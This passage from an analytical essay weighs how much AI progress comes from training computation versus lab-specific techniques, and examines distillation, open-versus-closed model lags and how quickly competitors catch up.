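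| OpenAI | 0.81 | 0.69 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 0.74 | 0.66 | 9 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 0.67 | 0.20 | 7 |
| Google | 0.63 | 0.20 | 6 |
| Meta | 0.54 | 0.28 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.28 | 0.22 | 2 |

Developer effects account for 14% to 18% of the variation in scores. In the full sample, computation accounts for 32%, and 47% is left over as differences between individual models. Among models from the ten main developers, one at the 90th percentile of these leftover differences uses computation 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th percentile, after adjusting for developer and period. Some of this gap is probably error in the computation estimates, and some comes from models built for purposes other than answering exam questions.

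People usually suspect OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI of having secret techniques, but the study provides almost no evidence about these labs because the standard errors of their estimated effects are nearly as large as the effects. For OpenAI, the 95% confidence interval runs from five times less efficient than the small developers to about 550 times more efficient. OpenAI's models are far bigger than the small developers' models, so a small error in β causes a large error in the score that the formula predicts for OpenAI.

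The reference group may also make the comparison understate the main developers' lead. Of the 809 models, 687 come from outside the ten main developers, and many of these must be adapted versions of the same few base models, because 770 of the models in the data derive from only 211. A hobbyist's version of Meta's Llama probably counts as a small developer's model, even though Meta trained nearly all of it.

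Nvidia's estimate may also be unreliable despite its small standard error. Mertens and colleagues ran a separate regression on the larger half of the ten developers' models, and Nvidia came last. Taken literally, the coefficients imply that every other developer is at least 20,000 times as efficient as Nvidia. That number isn't credible and probably depends on very few Nvidia models, but the result shows that a developer's factor for small models may be no guide to its efficiency with large ones.

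### A small model cut from a large one

Mertens and colleagues also looked at the smallest model from a main developer to reach a modest score of 15%. Google's Flan-UL2 reached it at the start of 2023 with about 1.3e23 FLOP. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later reached it with about 2.4e21 FLOP, a 50-fold reduction. In their decomposition, shared progress and Nvidia's developer effect contributed about equally to this reduction. When they included small developers, the reduction was close to 8,000-fold, but they did not publish the details of that result.

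But Nvidia did not train Minitron from scratch. Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, describe how they made it from Nemotron-4 15B, a model with 15.6 billion parameters:

1. They ran the large model on 1,024 samples of text and measured how active each part of the network was.
2. They ranked the parts and removed the least important ones.
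3. They retrained what was left on 94 billion tokens, teaching it to match the large model's probabilities for the next token.

The last step is distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. Multiplying 6 by 4.2 billion parameters and 94 billion tokens gives 2.4e21 FLOP, the amount in the study. The large model had already trained on 8 trillion tokens, which took about 7.5e23 FLOP, six times as much as Flan-UL2. The 50-fold reduction disappears if that earlier training is counted.

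It's fair to leave out the large model's training when a developer has that model anyway and wants a cheap small one. Muralidharan and colleagues needed up to 40 times fewer tokens for each additional model than training from scratch. They put the compute saving for the whole family of three, including the original, at 1.8-fold, which is useful but far less than 50-fold.

Nvidia published the method and released the code and models, so it isn't secret. Microsoft, second in the table, is known for its small Phi models, which Epoch AI's newsletter mentions as an example of what synthetic data can do. Mertens and colleagues define their "secret sauce" broadly enough to include good data and teacher models. A large developer effect therefore means that a developer did something that others in the sample mostly did not do, though they may have known how.

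### From Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5

The claim about the frontier is based on comparing the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, or by 2.5 in log-odds. Mertens and colleagues estimate the computation at 10^23.9 FLOP for Llama 2 70B and 10^27.6 for GPT-4.5, a 5,000-fold increase. Multiplying the difference in exponents, 3.7, by β gives a predicted rise of 2.9 in log-odds, so computation alone more than accounts for the actual rise.

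The figure of 80% to 90% is instead the share of each model's performance that comes from computation, which is 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5. These shares depend on where the counting starts. The published shares follow from the coefficients if computation is counted from about 1e18 FLOP, but starting from 1e21 would give a little over 60% and a little over 80%, respectively. The breakdown of the rise is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the starting point.

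It does depend on how much computation was used to train GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has not disclosed. For closed models, Mertens and colleagues used third-party estimates of parameters and tokens from the LifeArchitect website. The site's author, Alan D. Thompson, notes that in mixture-of-experts models the total parameter count can be ten times the number active for each token. Only the active parameters should count towards training computation, so using the total would badly overstate it.

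Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4.5 took 6.4e25 FLOP, about a sixtieth of the study's figure, though it labels the estimate low-precision. In an analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI also estimates that the training run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can do about 1e15 FLOP a second at the usual 16-bit precision. Even 100,000 of them running at that rate for 165 days would deliver only 1.4e27 FLOP, about a third of what the study assumes.

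The table repeats the breakdown with two changes, made separately. The middle column uses Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5. The last column keeps the study's estimate but uses the coefficients from the regression on larger models, where β is only 0.467.

| Contribution to the rise in log-odds | As published | Epoch AI's estimate | Coefficients for larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | +2.9 | +1.5 | +1.7 |
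| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.8 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | +0.1 | −0.7 |

Computation is still the largest item in every column, but it no longer explains the whole rise. Mertens and colleagues concluded from the −1.3 in the first column that GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's standards. This inefficiency disappears with Epoch AI's estimate, so it may never have existed.

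These recalculations are rough, because correcting the computation estimates for all the closed models would also change β. Errors in those estimates may partly explain why β is so low among larger models. If the study overestimated the computation of OpenAI's other models in the same way, OpenAI's developer effect should also be higher. Mertens and colleagues checked that their results hold with different measures of time and different curve shapes, but neither check would reveal a mistake in the computation figures.

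### Other tests, and reasoning models

MMLU-Pro is mainly a test of knowledge, and developers can train for a particular test. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems. The gain shared by all developers was 11, compared with 7.5 on MMLU-Pro, and the gap between a developer's efficient and inefficient models was 186-fold, compared with 41-fold. Mertens and colleagues suspect that some developers had aimed for good maths results. Computation accounted for less of frontier performance than on MMLU-Pro, about three-quarters.

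Nobody appears to have replicated the study directly. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, which uses thousands of open models, including many from the same leaderboard. For each amount of computation, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed, then checked whether models from the next few months exceeded it more often.

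From mid-2024 to early 2025, the best score at a given amount of computation stayed about the same on MMLU-Pro but kept rising on maths. The MMLU-Pro result fits the lack of shared progress between Mertens and colleagues' last two periods. Zhang, Jin and colleagues also found that base models already come close to the best post-trained ones on MMLU-Pro, but fall well short of them on maths and on following instructions. Secret post-training techniques would therefore barely show up on MMLU-Pro, the test that Mertens and colleagues chose.

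The study also leaves out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because its data do not include the computation these models use while answering. In a footnote, Mertens and colleagues report that adding them back makes frontier progress less dependent on scale, although computation is still the largest factor. The omission matters even though ten models are few, because reasoning was the clearest case of a technique that one lab had before the others, and progress since March 2025 has depended heavily on it.

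Among later releases, models trained with more computation were not always better. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* reports that GPT-5 was the better model despite a smaller final training run. xAI's Grok 4 had more pre-training data than any earlier model, but *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the AI news site Transformer, reports that people did not judge it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some suspect that it lacked improvements that other labs had. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) also describes Grok 3 and Grok 4 as probably inefficient for their size. However, the regression, which uses data that end before Grok 4, puts xAI slightly ahead of OpenAI and Anthropic.

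Epoch AI thinks that developing GPT-5 probably took more computation in total than developing GPT-4.5, once experiments are included, so GPT-5 is not evidence that computation has stopped mattering. The regression counts only the computation used to train the finished model. A lab that can run more experiments should find more good techniques, so a developer effect may itself result from having more computation. *Keeping up with the GPTs* makes a similar argument, noting that OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of computation, developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models.

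### Leads that change, and recipes that no longer exist

The formula assigns each developer a single effect for the whole two and a half years. If OpenAI had been far ahead in 2023 and level with everybody else by 2025, the formula would give it a moderate lead throughout and count the changes among the model effects. Because each developer's effect is constant, it can't show whether secret techniques last.

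A developer's efficiency can change over time. Meta claims in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) that, after rebuilding its training methods over nine months, it can match its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the computation. Meta estimated this from a series of small models and has not published the details. If the claim is true, Meta's efficiency improved in those nine months by more than the study's gap between Meta and either DeepSeek or OpenAI.

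Whitfill's objection, that labs choose their budgets knowing how good their algorithms are, applies to almost all studies of this kind. A constant effect for each developer accounts for advantages that never change. But if a lab makes its biggest training runs just after finding a better recipe, the regression attributes the recipe's gains to computation. Whitfill suggests running experiments and looking for events that change a lab's budget without affecting its algorithms. A delayed delivery of chips might be one.

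Even a perfect breakdown would not show that Llama 2's recipe could have reached GPT-4.5's score with GPT-4.5's computation. No model from the first period used nearly that much computation, so the formula has to assume that newer recipes help by the same factor at every size. Mertens and colleagues tested this assumption by letting β differ between periods. It rose from 0.64 to 0.80, which was not statistically significant. But over the 3.7 powers of ten in computation between the two models, a difference of that size would be worth about 0.6 in log-odds, almost as much as all the shared progress the researchers found.

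Splitting the main developers' models by size also suggests that the factor varies with size. The estimated shared gain between the first and last periods is 1.7 for the smaller half and about 51 for the larger half. Both estimates are very uncertain, but they are consistent with the Transformer's growing advantage over older designs. The data also contain no failed training runs, so if a new technique keeps a huge run from breaking down, the analysis attributes the model's score to computation.

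## How quickly competitors catch up

Release dates can show how long a lab keeps an advantage, which Mertens and colleagues couldn't determine. If one lab releases a model that reaches a certain score in January and a competitor's model matches it in May, the first lab had a technical lead of four months.

### From o1-preview to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. The company said it used reinforcement learning, but withheld the algorithm, the training problems and the amount of computation. It also showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, so competitors couldn't train on the original text.

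DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and R1 matched several scores that o1-preview had reached first. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, counts this as a gap of 4.3 months. DeepSeek published its training method, R1's weights and several smaller models that it had trained on R1's answers.

Anthropic released its own reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, only five weeks after R1, probably too soon to have relied on DeepSeek's paper. Epoch AI has heard, though only by word of mouth, that Anthropic had a version working about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. According to the researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Willison (2025), many Chinese companies got roughly level with the best open models in only six months, and some began work on large models only after DeepSeek's success.

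Followers could also catch up with less computation. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4e24 FLOP to train and o1 about 4e25, though the figure for o1 is speculative.

The 4.3 months is the time between the two releases, but OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so its lead in the technique may have been longer. o1 stayed at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index for a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Only GPT-4 led for longer, at roughly a year. A lab can end its own model's lead by releasing a better one, so a lab's lead may be longer than its model's.

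### Lags measured in 2026

Most measurements compare open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed models, which people can use only through the developer or its partners. Many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese labs that have far less computing power than OpenAI or Anthropic. The main figures come from Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models* and from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models.

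| Source | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models on its index, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | The same, January to May 2026 | 4 |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models on its index, since 2023 | 7 (range 4 to 14) |
| *How far behind are open models* | Open and closed models on public benchmarks, 2026 | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models* | The same on private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |
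| AISI | GLM-5.2 and closed models on cyber tasks, 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 and closed models on cyber tasks, October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models on furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 |

The four-month figure depends on a generous definition of catching up. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the index many times from resampled benchmark scores and counted the open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the average lag is six months.

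The two rules can give different lags for Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese lab Moonshot released in April 2026. It scored 151.6 on the index, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). Under the strict rule, it was at least five months behind at release. But the margins of error are several points wide, so under the 5% rule it could count as level with Gemini 3 Pro, and its lag would be measured from the release of a later model.

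Open models trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points in those months, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. "Four months" may therefore make the gap sound smaller than it is. Epoch AI also warns that it may have understated the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed labs don't always release their best models.

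*How far behind are open models* measured the time between a closed model first crossing a benchmark score, usually a multiple of 5%, and an open model doing the same. This lag was almost twice as long on benchmarks whose questions are private, probably because developers of open models aim more of their training at public tests or fail to filter the questions out of their data. The lag was shortest around R1's release and has grown since on both kinds of benchmark.

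Other problems could make the private lag look longer than it is. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and those companies' versions sometimes perform slightly worse. Closed models also get tested more often, which gives them more chances to reach a given score by luck.

The seven-month lag for Chinese models covers years when the best open models were not Chinese. Before Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, Chinese open models lagged notably more than open models as a whole. Since then, the two lags have been nearly the same.

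#### Cyber tasks

AISI found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, about evenly on narrow cyber tasks. On cyber ranges, which test longer sequences of actions, it was closer to Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. These comparisons suggest a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with the 6 to 10 months AISI had measured for models from most of 2025. AISI did not tune its setup for the open models, so its figures may slightly overstate their lag.

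If an open model matches an older closed model, the older model's age doesn't measure how much the newest closed models have improved. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen, and GLM-5.2 matched neither. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. The Decoder reports in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* that Moonshot's later Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading US models when AISI and CAISI tested it together.

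The same problem affects general benchmarks. On an index from the company Artificial Analysis, GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months, but Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60 (yaroslavvb (2026), *How far behind is open-source AI?*).

### How fast matching an old model gets cheaper

Another measure of catching up is how quickly the computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of capability falls. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, estimates that this computation falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year for competitors matching an earlier frontier model.

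This can be turned into a lag for a lab with a tenth of the leader's computation. If the cost falls by a factor of r a year, the lab has to wait

t = ln(10) / ln(r)

years before it can afford the leader's old result. That gives 10 months for r = 16 and just under 7 months for r = 60. The lag of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks corresponds to r between 16 and 32, so MIRI's lower estimates are at least consistent with it. The match is only rough, because computing budgets do not always differ by a factor of ten.

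The estimate of a 16-fold saving in computation each year looks too high over longer periods. In Patel's podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026), Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, says he thinks a developer with GPT-3's computation could now train a model somewhat better than GPT-4. GPT-4 took about 70 times as much computation as GPT-3. A 70-fold saving over the nearly three and a half years since GPT-4's release is only about 3.5-fold a year, though the true figure would be higher if the new model were much better than GPT-4. At 16-fold a year, the saving would exceed 12,000-fold, and matching GPT-4 would take only 1.7e21 FLOP, less than a hundredth of what GPT-3 took.

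Critics of MIRI's estimate note that later models are more likely to have trained for the benchmarks, or to have seen the questions. Many later models also reason at length before answering, so they save computation in training but use more for each answer. And if the first model to reach a score was inefficient, as Grok may have been, any later model looks like a large advance. MIRI's figure therefore measures the training computation needed to match an earlier score by any available means, which can fall much faster than the computation needed to train an equally capable model from scratch.

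### How a technique gets from one lab to another

Techniques spread most simply through publication, which gave every lab the Transformer, the Chinchilla rule and R1's training method. Epoch AI notes that large labs also follow academic research and can copy ideas from open models, so publication doesn't necessarily narrow the gap.

Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Some have moved from OpenAI to Mistral, a smaller French lab, but well-funded labs can attract more people. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

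A lab can also work out a technique once it knows that somebody else has succeeded. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon achieved after the first had shown it was possible. Its best-documented example is DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Within seven months of its release, a small academic team that knew only the outline of the design had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold. It scored about 80% on a standard measure, compared with about 90% for AlphaFold 2, but the academics used roughly half the computation.

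These routes take time even when they work. A lab that understood a rival's new technique on the day of release might still need three months to train a model with it, while the rival kept improving. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, still use much more computation on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not spared them most of the computation that research requires.

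### Distillation

A developer can distill another company's model by training on a large number of its answers, without knowing how the model works. In 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling from Claude. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with the model. If each contained about 10,000 tokens, as Lambert suggests, the total would be 100 billion tokens, which he thinks could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. By comparison, DeepSeek used 800,000 examples, or about 4 billion tokens, to train smaller models on R1's answers.

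The results of distillation depend on the size of the model being trained. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME after training on R1's answers, compared with R1's own 79.8%. The version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9%. The benefit also varies by test. Distillation from R1 was equivalent to increasing pre-training computation several-fold on graduate-level science questions and at least 100-fold on maths. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the computation needed several-fold across a broad range of abilities, which would narrow a tenfold disadvantage but not remove it.

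It is hard to tell how much particular labs have relied on distillation. Some people look for it by comparing the words and phrases that different models overuse. This comparison suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give such evidence, and has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models trained on DeepSeek's data. Web pages full of AI-written text could produce similar traces even if no lab set out to copy a rival.

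Even those who consider distillation important don't think it fully explains how competitors catch up. The investment firm Sequoia Capital argues that it closes the expensive last part of the gap for labs that already have strong base models, skilled researchers and substantial computing power. Lambert points out that learning to reason across many kinds of task usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness on cyber tasks. That would make sense if the teacher model refused most requests for help with attacks, leaving the student little to learn from.

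### Whether data explains the short lag

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel argues from the four-month lag that data is the main driver of progress. A competitor can extract data from a public model by asking it questions, but can't extract its learning rate or the details of its architecture. If hidden tricks of this kind drove most progress, he reasons, catching up would be harder than it is.

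He argues more broadly that models still learn very inefficiently. He estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens before adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. This inefficiency, he thinks, is why labs buy so much expert data, with hundreds of people contributing to a skill as narrow as polishing Word documents.

Patel also argues that bigger models can't remove the need for so much data. In the loss formula given earlier, parameters contribute the term A / N^α and data the term B / D^β. With the best division of a computing budget, the first term is β/α times the second. An infinitely large model would reduce the first term to zero, so the data term could grow by a factor of 1 + β/α without raising the loss. The amount of data could then shrink by a factor of

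(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the original Chinchilla values, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, this comes to about 8.5. Patel rounds it to ten, which is tiny compared with the difference in how much data models and people need to learn. If the formula holds, scale alone can't make today's models learn from as little data as a person does.

Patel's inference from the lag is weaker. With o1 and R1, the technique that spread was a training method. R1-Zero learned long reasoning without worked examples, and its base model's training text ended two months before OpenAI released o1-preview, so it can't have learned the technique by copying o1's answers. The lag can therefore be short even when a new method is responsible for the progress, because competitors can rediscover the method quickly. He also relied on one of the shortest published lags, which is about half the lag on private benchmarks.

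Greenblatt disputes Patel's view that expert data has been the main driver of progress. He thinks that removing the last two doublings of human expert data would not make a huge difference. He says practice environments for reinforcement learning are much better than in 2024 mainly because labs know which ones to build and use AI models to build them. He estimates that labs spend 10 to 20 times as much on computation as on data. Patel replied that oil makes up only 1.5% of GDP, yet the economy would stop without it. Expert data could still be important despite its small share of spending, but its high price doesn't show that it is the main cause of progress.

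Part of the disagreement is about what counts as data. Greenblatt considers better selection of web pages an algorithmic improvement, because it doesn't require experts to write anything. The 12-fold gain that Patel and Han later measured came entirely from public data sets. That gain supports Patel's belief that data matters, but competitors could download the same data sets without distilling anyone's model.

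Greenblatt suggested a test comparing two versions of post-training, one using today's methods with very few human experts and the other using 2024's methods with a great many. He expects the first to do quite well, but nobody has published such a comparison. If he is right, knowing how to build good environments is a technique that a lab can keep secret, and labs with better models can build more environments.

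### What could make leads longer

Unequal computation is the main reason to expect longer leads. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computation as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Techniques that work better in larger training runs add to this advantage. By Gundlach and colleagues' exponents, a lab gets about 2.4 times as much benefit from the Transformer as a competitor with a tenth of its computation. That ratio stays the same if both labs' computation grows at the same rate, but increases if the leader's grows faster. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that algorithmic progress might be half as fast at a fixed level of training computation, so a lab whose supply of chips stopped growing could fall behind even with access to every published idea.

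Some know-how is also hard to write down, and a competitor that copies a method from a paper still has to find its own bugs. Greenblatt suspects that researchers could have got interesting maths results years before o1 by applying reinforcement learning to GPT-3's reasoning, if they had set up the many details correctly. He and Patel both describe rumours of large training runs that went badly, some because of subtle bugs.

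Labs can also keep their best models for internal use or for selected customers. Competitors then can't distil from these models, and outside measurements don't include them. The labs themselves can still use them for research. Epoch AI thinks this benefit is noticeable but not yet decisive, and expects that to change within a few years.

### Predictions for the gap

SemiAnalysis, in *Are open models catching up*, expects the gap between the leading lab and its competitors to keep widening and narrowing. One lab moves ahead with a new approach, as OpenAI did with reasoning, and the others catch up once they work out what it did, because "nothing stays secret forever". On this view, an average lag over several years doesn't show these swings.

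If Patel is right, leads will stay short as long as data drives progress and labs sell access to their best models. Epoch AI thinks the gap between US and Chinese labs is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because export controls limit China's supply of chips. It also sees reasons the gap might widen, and Tang Jie of Zhipu AI has said that this may already be happening. Epoch AI is much less certain about the longer term, since China could make more of its own chips or rent them abroad.

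Short leads already matter to AI companies. Willison (2026) quotes a commentator who points out that labs recover much of the cost of a frontier model in the few months before competitors match it, so a delayed release can be expensive.

A lead of the same length could matter much more if AI systems take over AI research. Greenblatt expects them to take it over fully around 2030 or 2031, and thinks they could then make four or five years' worth of progress in one year. At that speed, a lab that started four months before its nearest competitor would make as much progress as takes 16 to 20 months today before the competitor began.
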